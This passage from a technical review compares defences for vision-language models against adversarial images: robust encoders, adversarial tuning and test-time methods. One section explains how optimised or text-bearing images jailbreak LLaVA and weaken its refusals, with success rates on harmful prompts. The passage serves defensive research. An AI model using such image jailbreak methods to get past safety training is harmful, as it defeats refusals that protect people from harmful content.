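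The scores at 16/255 are harder to interpret because a successful attack replaces the caption with one that scores close to zero. If every successful attack scores zero, the captions from failed attacks average about 30 with TeCoA⁴, 23 with FARE⁴ and 38 with Δ²LLaVA⁸. By this estimate, TeCoA⁴'s captions match the picture no worse than FARE⁴'s. A simpler explanation is that both encoders were trained at 4/255, and FARE also lost more zero-shot classification accuracy than TeCoA when attacks exceeded the training radius. Comparing LLaVA's captions for a picture with its captions for a blank image would test the suspicion directly.

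Malik and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with 10,000 steps, and those on FARE⁴ at 8/255 largely succeeded. Wang and colleagues' attacks on it at that radius succeeded only once in 60. The two tests used different images, target sentences, numbers of steps and versions of FARE⁴, so its resistance at 8/255 remains uncertain. Both groups found that systems built on web-pretrained robust encoders resisted attacks well at that radius.

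### Choosing an encoder before training LLaVA

Training LLaVA around every available encoder would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues looked for a cheap way to predict which ones would work. They used the alignment test described earlier, in which the AdvXL encoders kept much more of their robustness than encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet. With φ_R for the robust encoder and W for the linear layer that maps its output to CLIP's embeddings, the loss is

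$$L_{\text{align}}(W)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(1-\cos\big(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i),\,W\phi_R(x_i)\big)\right)$$

where B is the number of images in the batch. Both encoders stay frozen, and training takes six epochs.

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA with several encoders and attacked each system at 8/255 with their strongest attack. This attack runs APGD against several correct captions or answers in turn, then attacks the images on which it has not yet succeeded again at higher numerical precision. The caption scores are averages over COCO and Flickr30k, and the answer scores over four question-answering datasets.

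| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
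| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The alignment test correctly predicted that the two AdvXL encoders would beat the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16. This evidence is limited because only these three robust encoders appear in both experiments, and ViT-B/16 is also much smaller than the other two. The test may be useful for rejecting unsuitable encoders, but nobody has shown that it can rank good ones. It uses attacks at only 1/255, and FARE⁴ would probably do well on it because its training keeps it close to CLIP.

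AdvXLCLIP-L, unlike the other two AdvXL encoders, was not fine-tuned on ImageNet. It has the same encoder size and, in this comparison, the same image size as FARE⁴, but its caption score under attack is more than three times as high. AdvXLCLIP-H, which is twice as large, scored 44.2, less than 3 points above AdvXLCLIP-L.

A weaker attack would have hidden much of this difference. When APGD used only one correct caption as its label, FARE⁴ scored 39.0 and AdvXLCLIP-L 64.1. The stronger attack cut those scores by a further two thirds for FARE⁴ and about a third for AdvXLCLIP-L.

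### Does staying close to CLIP set a ceiling?

Malik and colleagues think this gap confirms their view that compatibility with CLIP limits FARE and similar methods, but the comparison leaves two doubts.

The paper is unclear about how FARE⁴ was added to LLaVA. It says that all the systems in the table had standard two-stage LLaVA training, but it also calls the robust CLIP baselines "plug-and-play". If Malik and colleagues dropped FARE⁴ into a finished LLaVA, then AdvXLCLIP-L had a language model that had learned to use its vectors, while FARE⁴ did not. The clean scores are slight evidence that they did this. FARE⁴ lowered the COCO captioning score by 10% and the TextVQA score by 28% relative to CLIP, almost the same as the losses of 11% and 26% in Schlarmann and colleagues' drop-in tests. Training a language model around FARE⁴ might have recovered some of that loss, but not if the encoder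 had already discarded the information.

The difference in the amount of adversarial training is a larger problem. AdvXLCLIP-L had vastly more of it than FARE⁴ and is also not tied to CLIP's embedding space. Neither group ran an experiment that varied only one of these factors.

Results from encoders that were freer to depart from CLIP but had little adversarial training suggest that the amount of training matters more than the freedom. Sim-CLIP's loss doesn't include the original encoder, yet Sim-CLIP⁴ is no more robust than FARE⁴. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 never had to match CLIP, and it does worse. TeCoA⁴ can also move far from CLIP's image embeddings, but in Wang and colleagues' tests at 8/255, LLaVA averaged 16.9 with TeCoA⁴ and 17.9 with FARE⁴. None of these is a clean test, because ViT-B/16 is smaller and the language model probably wasn't trained on vectors like TeCoA⁴'s. Staying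 close to CLIP may limit robustness once an encoder has been trained on billions of attacked images, but testing this would require training with FARE's loss at that scale.

### Why does adversarial tuning ruin an ordinary model?

Both groups tried adversarial instruction tuning on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and it failed for both. Wang and colleagues report only "a completely crashed model". In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The model also gained no robustness, scoring 1.3 on COCO captions and 0.4 on Flickr30k under the strongest attack at 8/255.

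Adding attacks to the first training stage, which updates only the connecting layer, raised the clean caption score to 60.8 but didn't make the model robust.

A likely reason is that an attacker can move ordinary CLIP's vectors almost anywhere. In Malik and colleagues' experiment the encoder was frozen, so the language model was given vectors that described the wrong scene, paired with the right answer. Its best option was to rely less on the image and guess from the question, which would also make it worse on clean images, as happened in this experiment. With a robust encoder, the vectors still describe roughly the right scene after an attack, so the language model can learn to correct for the change.

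Malik and colleagues applied the same tuning to LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L, using three PGD steps at 4/255. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, it raised the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, it lowered the caption score from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. The tuning made no difference under the weaker one-caption attack at 4/255.

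As in Wang and colleagues' results, adversarial tuning adds much less than the robust encoder does, and it helps question answering more than captioning. This may be because a short answer depends on a few probabilities that tuning can protect, while a good caption needs details that the encoder must supply.

### Should the vision encoder keep learning?

The groups disagree about what to do with the encoder during adversarial tuning. Wang and colleagues let it learn at one twentieth of the normal learning rate, while Malik and colleagues found it better to freeze it. Their stage-by-stage study gives these average caption scores under the strongest attack at 8/255:

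| Attacks used in | Encoder frozen in instruction tuning | Encoder updated |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 43.5 | 35.1 |
| Both training stages | 42.0 | 36.8 |

The same system scored 41.6 without any adversarial tuning, so updating the encoder made it less robust than skipping that tuning. Clean scores rose slightly.

The damage appeared only under strong attacks. With the one-caption attack at 4/255, COCO scores were between 101.8 and 103.3 with an updated encoder and 102.5 with a frozen one. This suggests that three PGD steps were too weak to maintain what the encoder had learned in pretraining, so it came to resist only weak attacks. However, more steps might not help. With the encoder frozen, three steps gave a caption score of 43.5, slightly higher than the 42.7 from five steps and the 42.1 from one.

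These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Wang and colleagues didn't test a frozen encoder, so Δ²LLaVA might have performed even better with one. Malik and colleagues don't report trying a much lower learning rate for the encoder, which could have prevented the loss. Δ²LLaVA⁸ also trained against stronger attacks. Until someone varies the learning rate alone, freezing the encoder is the safer choice, because a direct comparison supports it and it needs less memory.

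### AdPO trains the encoder through a language model

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reversed the arrangement by using a language model to train the encoder, which was then put into other systems as a drop-in replacement. The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

AdPO needs no labels or human preferences. For each ImageNet picture x, it first makes an attacked version z with FARE's attack. TinyLLaVA, a small multimodal language model with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, then describes both pictures. Its description of the clean one, y_w, is the preferred answer, and its description of the attacked one, y_l, is the rejected answer. The main loss is

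$$L_{\text{PIO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid z)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives a description, π_ref is the same probability from a frozen copy of the original model, σ(a) is 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the good description becomes more likely for the clean picture or the bad one becomes less likely for the attacked picture. Training changes only the vision encoder's weights.

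Nothing in this loss asks for a correct description of the attacked picture. AdPO therefore adds a second term, which raises the probability p_t of each token of the good description when the model receives the attacked picture:

$$L_{\text{AIO}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

As in Sim-CLIP's loss, sg is a stop-gradient. The gradient of each term in the sum is therefore −∇p_t, whereas an ordinary next-token loss would give −∇p_t / p_t. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the ordinary loss makes the gradient 50 times larger. Removing the factor 1/p_t stops the most unlikely tokens from dominating training. Liu and colleagues made this change because they expected the ordinary loss to overfit.

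Liu, Gui and colleagues included the ordinary loss in the first version of the paper, *AdPO* (2025). In both versions, they trained an encoder at 2/255 and tested it in LLaVA. The table gives averages over the same four tasks as before.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| AdPO², 2025 version | 73.1 | 36.4 | 23.0 |
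| AdPO², 2026 version | 75.1 | 46.0 | 32.7 |

The 2026 encoder loses about a point on clean images, and at 4/255 it beats even FARE⁴, which was trained at that radius and averaged 26.3. Most of the improvement over FARE² came between the 2025 and 2026 versions. On VQAv2 at 4/255, the 2025 encoder scored 23.1%, within a tenth of a point of FARE², and the 2026 encoder scored 37.6%. If the reweighted loss was the only change, it improved robustness more than learning from preferences did.

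The lead over FARE may be smaller than it looks in the table. The FARE² scores are identical to Schlarmann and colleagues', so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and may have attacked a different random set of images. They also don't mention the higher-precision round that Malik and colleagues used to break the surviving images. AdPO did better than FARE⁴ when Malik and colleagues tested it with that round included, but both remained weak compared with LLaVA built around AdvXLCLIP-L. Malik and colleagues cite the 2025 version of AdPO, so the much stronger 2026 results still need an independent test.

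AdPO doesn't depend on CLIP, because its loss needs only a vision encoder and a language model that can describe pictures. Liu and colleagues also applied it to Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder isn't based on CLIP. With AdPO, the model scored 124.8 on clean COCO images, compared with 124.3 for the original model and 118.5 with FARE's training. Under attack, it scored 78.3 with AdPO and 61.8 with FARE.

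## Do robust encoders stop jailbreaks carried by images?

Robust encoders make jailbreaks much less effective when a program has adjusted an image's pixels to stop the model from refusing. LLaVA with a robust encoder responds to such an image roughly as it does to an ordinary one, so it still answers some harmful requests. Robust encoders protect much less against harmful instructions written legibly in the image, and not at all against attacks in the text prompt.

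### How can an image weaken a refusal?

A language model refuses a harmful request when its safety training has made a refusal more probable than an answer. In a multimodal language model, these probabilities depend on image vectors as well as words. An attacker with access to the gradients can therefore search for an image that shifts the probabilities towards harmful replies. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) describes two versions of this attack. One makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to help, and the other makes it more likely to write hateful text in general.

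The attacker doesn't need to dictate an exact answer, unlike in a targeted attack. Once a reply has begun by agreeing, the model is more likely to answer than to refuse. A single image can also work with many requests that weren't used to make it.

Malik and colleagues point out that images are easier to manipulate than text because pixel values vary almost continuously, while text consists of separate tokens. An attacker can make small changes to many pixels and probably produce image vectors unlike anything in the model's safety training.

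A robust encoder should limit jailbreaks carried by altered images. If it gives the altered image nearly the same vectors as the harmless original, the language model should reply much as usual. The encoder can't make the model refuse more often than usual.

This argument weakens as the perturbation radius grows. Every possible image lies within 128/255 of a plain mid-grey one, so an encoder stable at that radius would have to give all images nearly the same embedding, which would make it useless. Any resistance to such large changes must have another cause, such as the difficulty of finding an image that jailbreaks the model.

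### Forty harmful prompts

Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5 7B with 40 harmful prompts. Eleven asked for attacks on people's identity, 13 for disinformation, and 13 for help with crime, while three concerned threats to humanity. They made the images with VisualAdv, an attack Qi and colleagues published in 2023. They ran the attack directly against LLaVA with each encoder. The table gives the number of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

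| Attack radius | Original CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

At a radius of 16/255, four times the radius used to train the robust encoders, the attack doubled the number of harmful answers with CLIP. It added only two with FARE⁴ and none with TeCoA⁴. At 64/255, it added 24 with CLIP, 10 with FARE⁴ and 9 with TeCoA⁴.

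Even without an attack, LLaVA gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts, whichever encoder it used. At perturbation sizes of 16/255 and 32/255, FARE⁴ brings the attacked model back near this rate but doesn't make it safer than the unattacked model. LLaVA with FARE⁴ complied with eight of the 13 disinformation prompts before any attack.

The two robust encoders performed alike, but their protection seems to have varied with the type of prompt. Schlarmann and colleagues concluded instead that both were equally effective for every type. With FARE⁴, an attack at 64/255 raised the number of identity prompts LLaVA complied with from three to nine of 11, and the number of crime prompts from one to two. With CLIP, LLaVA complied with all 11 identity prompts under the same attack, and its count on crime prompts rose from one to nine. Identity prompts may have remained the weak point because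 VisualAdv builds its images around hateful sentences, but these groups are too small to be sure.

Forty prompts also can't measure the overall benefit precisely. At 16/255, the shares of harmful answers were 60% with CLIP and 37.5% with FARE⁴, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of this gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{40}+\frac{0.375\times0.625}{40}}\approx0.109$$

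and the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 44 points. The true benefit could therefore be negligible or almost twice the measured one. The intervals are about 9 to 51 points at 32/255 and 15 to 50 at 64/255. Measuring the gap at 16/255 to within 5 points either way would take about 730 prompts.

Both systems received the same prompts, so their answers aren't independent. If FARE⁴ made nine harmful answers harmless and changed no others, the interval at 16/255 would narrow to about 10 to 35 points. If many answers changed in both directions, the interval could widen enough to include zero. The published totals don't show which happened.

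All 40 answers for a given encoder and radius also depend on the same attack image. A second run of the attack might produce a more effective image, and adding prompts wouldn't show whether it could. Schlarmann and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because research on jailbreak attacks is still active.

### A larger test of toxic replies

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues ran VisualAdv against five versions of LLaVA with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for provoking offensive text. The attacker again had full access to each system. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored every reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic. The table gives the number of toxic replies.

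| System | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| LLaVA with Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| LLaVA built around AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same system with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, FARE⁴ reduced the share of toxic replies by about 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 29 points if the replies are independent. This supports the finding from the 40 prompts that robust encoders help at this radius.

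At 128/255, LLaVA gave 626 toxic replies with FARE⁴ and 541 with CLIP. This difference of 85 may be partly due to the particular attack images, because the counts evidently vary a good deal from one image to another. CLIP's count fell by 70 when the radius rose from 16/255 to 64/255, although the attacker can use every image at the larger radius that the smaller one allows. It is therefore safer to conclude that FARE⁴ no longer helps at 128/255 than that it makes LLaVA more vulnerable. The extra replies were mostly obscene or insulting, but attacks on people's identity were still less common with FARE⁴ than with CLIP (40 compared with 104).

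At 128/255, the system built around AdvXLCLIP-L gave about half as many toxic replies as the one built around CLIP. It gave no more at 128/255 than at 64/255. Adversarial instruction tuning removed only another 10 to 21 toxic replies. As with captions and questions, most of the benefit seems to come from large-scale adversarial pretraining of the encoder.

However, Malik and colleagues report no results for unattacked images, so the 217 toxic replies from the AdvXLCLIP-L system at 16/255 might be close to its normal number or well above it. Training a new LLaVA around a different encoder could also change how often it produces offensive text without an attack. The test therefore supports a ranking of the systems under attack, but it can't establish how much of each system's toxicity the attack caused.

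Toxicity is also a narrow measure of a jailbreak. Detoxify rates how offensive language is, so polite, accurate instructions for a crime could get a low score. Schlarmann and colleagues tested that danger more directly with crime prompts, but they used only 13.

### Jailbreak images made on other models

Hossain and Imteaj tested robust encoders against jailbreaks in September 2024. They trained their encoder, Sim-CLIP+, with image perturbations of up to 4/255, comparing clean and attacked images in the same way as Sim-CLIP. They put it into two versions of LLaVA, one with the language model Vicuna-7B and the other with Llama-2-13B, which has had more safety training.

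Hossain and Imteaj made their attack images on easier targets, MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA with Llama-2, apparently without computing gradients through any of the robust encoders. As in the earlier transfer tests with captions, resisting such images is weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who knows which encoder it contains.

The ImgJP attack tries to make the model agree to harmful requests. Against LLaVA with Llama-2, at 16/255, it succeeded in 28.0% of cases with CLIP, 18.3% with FARE⁴ and 15.0% with Sim-CLIP+. With Vicuna, the figures were 34.0%, 24.0% and 19.3%. Each of the test's 25 instructions counts for four percentage points, so Sim-CLIP+'s lead over FARE⁴ is about one instruction.

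Hossain and Imteaj also ran VisualAdv with 100 prompts. For LLaVA with Llama-2 at 16/255, they report that 43% of replies with CLIP had at least one of six toxic attributes, compared with 48% with FARE⁴ and 34% with Sim-CLIP+. FARE⁴ appears slightly worse than the undefended CLIP, but a difference of five replies in 100 could easily be chance. At 128/255, FARE⁴ did better than CLIP, with 36% against 62%, while Sim-CLIP+ stayed at 34%.

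These percentages also contain an error. With CLIP at 16/255, the reported share of replies with the attribute "toxicity" is 48%, but the share with any of the six attributes, including toxicity, is only 43%. The figures for LLaVA with Vicuna, 60% and 52%, have the same contradiction. The results are too unreliable to rank FARE⁴ against Sim-CLIP+.

### When the image contains readable instructions

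An attacker can avoid pixel optimisation by writing the harmful request as text in the picture, so that filters on the typed prompt don't catch it. *FigStep* is a benchmark of such images. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), this attack often works on a wide range of models, including ones with safety training. A related attack, HADES, combines written instructions with a harmful picture and optimised pixel changes, and has succeeded against both open and commercial systems.

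Adversarial training isn't designed to stop readable instructions, because writing is part of a picture's content. An encoder that ignored writing couldn't read a road sign or a menu. A perfect encoder would accurately pass on a harmful instruction written in a picture, so only the language model's safety training or a separate filter could stop the reply.

Hossain and Imteaj's tests with HADES fit this account. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for two categories of harmful instruction.

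| Language model and encoder | Violence | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, CLIP | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, FARE⁴ | 74.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, Sim-CLIP+ | 64.1% | 73.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, CLIP | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, FARE⁴ | 77.0% | 74.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Sim-CLIP+ | 72.3% | 74.0% |

Robust encoders lowered the success rates, but between 64% and 77% of the attacks still worked. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the written text from the effects of the picture and the pixel changes, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. The encoders may have blocked the optimised changes, or they may have left the model less able to read the instructions and therefore to follow them. FARE⁴ makes LLaVA worse at reading even on clean images.

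If poor reading accounts for much of the improvement, an encoder that reads text better could make this kind of jailbreak easier. LLaVA with ΔCLIP reads text almost as well as ordinary LLaVA, so it might follow instructions written in images more often than LLaVA with FARE⁴ does, even if it resists optimised images far better. Testing both systems on the same written instructions, with no pixel optimisation, would show whether this happens.

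### Pixel attacks that turn into writing

Attacks on very robust systems can also produce writing in the image. In Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks on Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, parts of the target sentence, which was about selling stocks, seemed to appear in the images, although the attack was not instructed to draw letters. They compare this with earlier work in which ordinary pixel attacks on adversarially trained models produced meaningful changes to the picture.

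This is probably because a robust encoder hardly responds to changes that look like noise. To change its output much, the attack has to add something the encoder recognises. If the model can read text in images, the most direct way to suggest a sentence is to write it in the image.

Something similar may have happened with FARE⁴ at 8/255. Wang and colleagues attacked a photograph of a motorcycle with the same target sentence, which begins with the word "Sell", and LLaVA described "a Sellwood sign" at the side of the road. LLaVA didn't repeat the target sentence, but it seems to have read part of the sentence as lettering in the scene.

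Visible writing in an image may alert an honest user, but it doesn't hinder a jailbreak, because the user made the image. As encoders become more robust, the best optimised attack may therefore start to look like written instructions, which encoders aren't meant to block.

Wang and colleagues suggest training LLaVA on attacks that use images of text, but leave this for future work. Such training would have to teach the language model to read instructions in images without obeying harmful ones. They observed writing in sample images, but didn't count how often it appeared or check whether it also appears in jailbreak images, which have no fixed target sentence.

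### Attacks through the text prompt

A jailbreak in the typed prompt doesn't pass through the vision encoder, so these defences don't affect it. Schlarmann et al. and Wang et al. both list text attacks as outside their scope. A robust version of CLIP's text encoder wouldn't help LLaVA either, because LLaVA doesn't use that encoder.

The language model's own safety training therefore still matters. Hossain and Imteaj found that, with ordinary CLIP, ImgJP and HADES both succeeded less often against Llama-2 than against Vicuna. They attribute this to Llama-2's more extensive safety training, but Llama-2 was also the larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

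Building a new system around a robust encoder could even weaken the system's refusals. Wang and colleagues note that instruction tuning can damage a language model's safety training, and both their systems and Malik and colleagues' AdvXLCLIP-L systems go through instruction tuning. A fair test would compare each new system with ordinary LLaVA on harmful prompts with no attack, since blocking manipulated images is of limited use if the model answers the same requests without them.

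## Can a defence applied at test time replace robust training?

A test-time defence leaves the trained model unchanged and processes the image or adapts the text prompt for each query. Some raise accuracy under attack as much as robust training does and lose much less accuracy on clean images. However, nearly all published scores were measured against attackers who don't know about the defence, and one of the best-known methods loses most of its robustness when they do. These defences are therefore an easy addition to a robust encoder, or a stopgap where none is available, but not a replacement for robust training.

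Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, divides test-time methods into those that update some of the model's parameters for each query and those that change only the image or its embedding. Of the two best-known examples for CLIP, both from spring 2025, one belongs to each group.

### Counterattacking a suspicious image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, started from an odd property of attacked images. They added a little random noise n to an image x and measured how far the embedding moved, relative to its length:

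$$\tau=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

Adding random noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, but stronger noise suddenly moved the attacked images' embeddings much further. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". They suggest that random noise hardly affects the few directions the attack exploited, but that would also be true of clean images, so their explanation is less well supported than the observation.

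Their defence, test-time counterattacks (TTC), uses this property to decide which images to alter. The program first adds random noise of up to 4/255 and computes τ. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version. Otherwise, it starts from the noise and runs PGD on the pixels to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|$$

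This procedure is almost the same as the attack used to train FARE, except that the defender runs it. It needs no label, because it only aims to move the image's embedding away from where the attacker put it. The final change to the image is a weighted average of the starting noise and the results of each step, with most weight on the last. With two steps, the weights are 1.6% for the noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second.

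The formula contains no term that favours the correct class, so the method works only if the easiest way out of the attacked position tends to lead back towards that class. Xing and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on 16 datasets, using two counterattack steps against attacks of radius 1/255 and five against attacks of radius 4/255. For comparison, they fine-tuned encoders at the same two radii.

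| Defence | Clean, 1/255 settings | Attacked at 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 settings | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| Random noise only | 61.6% | 3.9% | 61.6% | 0.1% |
| Average of nine flipped and cropped views | 61.8% | 33.3% | 61.8% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 35.6% | 10.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% | 37.6% | 10.7% |
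| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 46.2% | 3.7% |

TTC has the highest robust accuracy at both radii and keeps far more clean accuracy than the fine-tuned encoders. Random noise of the same size barely improves robust accuracy, so the optimisation is essential.

The comparison with fine-tuning favours TTC, though. The attacker computed gradients through the entire defence for each fine-tuned encoder, but only through ordinary CLIP for TTC, without knowing about the counterattack. The fine-tuned encoders were also weak examples, because Xing and colleagues trained them on TinyImageNet with two PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues' larger FARE⁴, trained on the full ImageNet, averaged 32.4% at 4/255 under a stronger attack.

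The rule for sparing clean images works unevenly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with TTC is the same as with random noise alone, which suggests that hardly any clean images triggered a counterattack. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. At an attack radius of 1/255, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy from 18.1% to 44.5% but lowers clean accuracy from 61.5% to 47.8%. The best number of steps also depends on the attack radius, which the defender usually doesn't know.

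TTC can also run on a fine-tuned encoder. At 1/255, it raised TeCoA's robust accuracy by 2.5 points, PMG-AFT's by 2.1 and FARE's by 13.9, while lowering clean accuracy by about 1 point or less. Robust encoders are robust because they barely respond to small pixel changes, but this also limits the effect of a counterattack. For the same reason, these combinations still need ordinary CLIP to compute τ. FARE with TTC reached 33.9% robust accuracy, less than ordinary CLIP with TTC, so this test gives no reason to use a robust encoder if the attacker doesn't know about the counterattack.

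### Voting among altered copies

Cropping or distorting an image can weaken an attack, which suggests a simpler defence along the lines of the averaging row in the table. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with robust test-time prompt tuning, which combines many altered copies of one image and adjusts the text prompt.

R-TPT uses 64 views of each image, consisting of the original and randomly altered copies. CLIP computes class probabilities for each view, and R-TPT selects the views with the most confident (lowest-entropy) predictions. It then takes one training step on the vectors for the words "a photo of a" to make those predictions even more confident. The encoders stay frozen, and R-TPT restores the original prompt before the next image.

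An earlier method, TPT, minimised the entropy of the average prediction instead. Sheng and colleagues showed that this quantity has two parts. With p^b for the prediction on view b, p̄ for the average and B for the number of selected views,

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big]$$

The second part makes the views agree, which is harmful if one of them is the attacked image. Suppose the image shows a dog, but the model gives wolf a probability of 0.99 on the attacked original. On a cropped copy, it gives dog 0.7 and wolf 0.3. The average favours wolf by 0.645 to 0.355, so forcing agreement pulls the copy's correct prediction towards wolf. R-TPT drops this part and keeps only the entropy of the separate predictions.

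The last step is a weighted vote. A view gets more weight if its embedding is close to those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. The embedding of an attacked original is usually far from those of its altered copies, so the original gets almost no weight.

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT on eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16 and a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. The results on one dataset, a set of aircraft photographs, can't be right, because accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy for every method, including undefended CLIP. The attack probably never ran on that dataset, so the averages below cover the other seven.

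| Method | Clean | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| TPT | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain average of all views | 63.4% | 35.2% |
| R-TPT | 66.4% | 43.7% |

Most of the robustness comes from averaging. Tuning the prompt and weighting the views add 8.5 points and recover the clean accuracy that plain averaging loses. An ablation with a different CLIP encoder also suggests that averaging matters most, since entropy minimisation without voting raised robust accuracy only from 2.4% to 3.6%.

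Sheng and colleagues also compare R-TPT with trained defences, using ViT-B/32 at 4/255. R-TPT averaged 57.1% clean and 36.6% robust accuracy, while FARE⁴ averaged 42.2% and 40.3%. However, they report 32.2% robust accuracy for TeCoA⁴ in this comparison and 13.1% in another experiment, although its clean scores are identical on every dataset. The most likely explanation is that the comparison reused adversarial images made against ordinary CLIP, which would inflate the trained encoders' robust accuracy. In the other experiment, where the attack seems to have targeted TeCoA⁴ itself, adding R-TPT raised robust accuracy from 13.1% to 21.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%.

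R-TPT was more robust than TTC in tests by another group. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 60.0% for R-TPT and 35.8% for TTC on ImageNet, and 82.1% and 18.4% on CIFAR-10. It also confirms that TTC lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images, in this case from 68.1% to 54.7%. Newer versions of prompt tuning improve on R-TPT. A-TPT, the method in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026), beat it by 5.0 points of robust accuracy with ViT-B/32.

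### Adding noise before LLaVA sees the image

R-TPT needs a list of classes to vote on, so it can't protect a model that writes free text. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested a much simpler defence on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, adding uniform or Gaussian noise to each image before the model received it. Under their strongest attack, this raised caption scores and question-answering accuracy from near zero to about the level of LLaVA with a robust encoder. Scores on clean images hardly changed.

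To find out why, they compared the vectors that LLaVA's language model receives for clean and attacked versions of the same picture. The average cosine similarity was 0.53, and adding enough noise to the attacked version raised it to 0.71. Noise also moved attacked images much further than clean ones. False stability, the resistance of attacked images to noise, apparently holds only when the noise is weak. Xing and colleagues also saw attacked images move further than clean ones once their noise was strong enough.

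Noise helps a robust system much less. In LLaVA built around AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning, the similarity was already about 0.95 and stayed there at every noise level.

Malik and colleagues did give the attacker some knowledge of this defence. Their attack used expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a change δ that works on average over the random noise n:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_n\big[L(x+\delta+n,p,y)\big]\ \approx\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(x+\delta+n_k,p,y)$$

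The attacker knows what kind of noise the system adds but not the exact values it will draw, so at each step the attacker draws K samples of noise, computes the loss for each noisy image and follows the average gradient. With K = 10, a step takes ten times as much computation, but the random error in the gradient shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2.

Noise still helped LLaVA under this attack. This is stronger evidence than surviving an attack that ignores the noise, but weaker than surviving a fully adaptive one. EOT changes only the attack's loss. An adaptive attacker would also vary the number of samples and steps, the step-size rule and the form of the loss until the attack worked. These settings could matter a great deal because APGD relies on the best image found so far, and when the loss is random, that image may score well only by chance. The attack can then fail because of poor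 settings, even if a harmful image exists within the radius.

Malik and colleagues say that the gain doesn't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, although they give no scores for such an attack. They recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the image is processed before it reaches the model, a condition that doesn't apply to a robust encoder's score.

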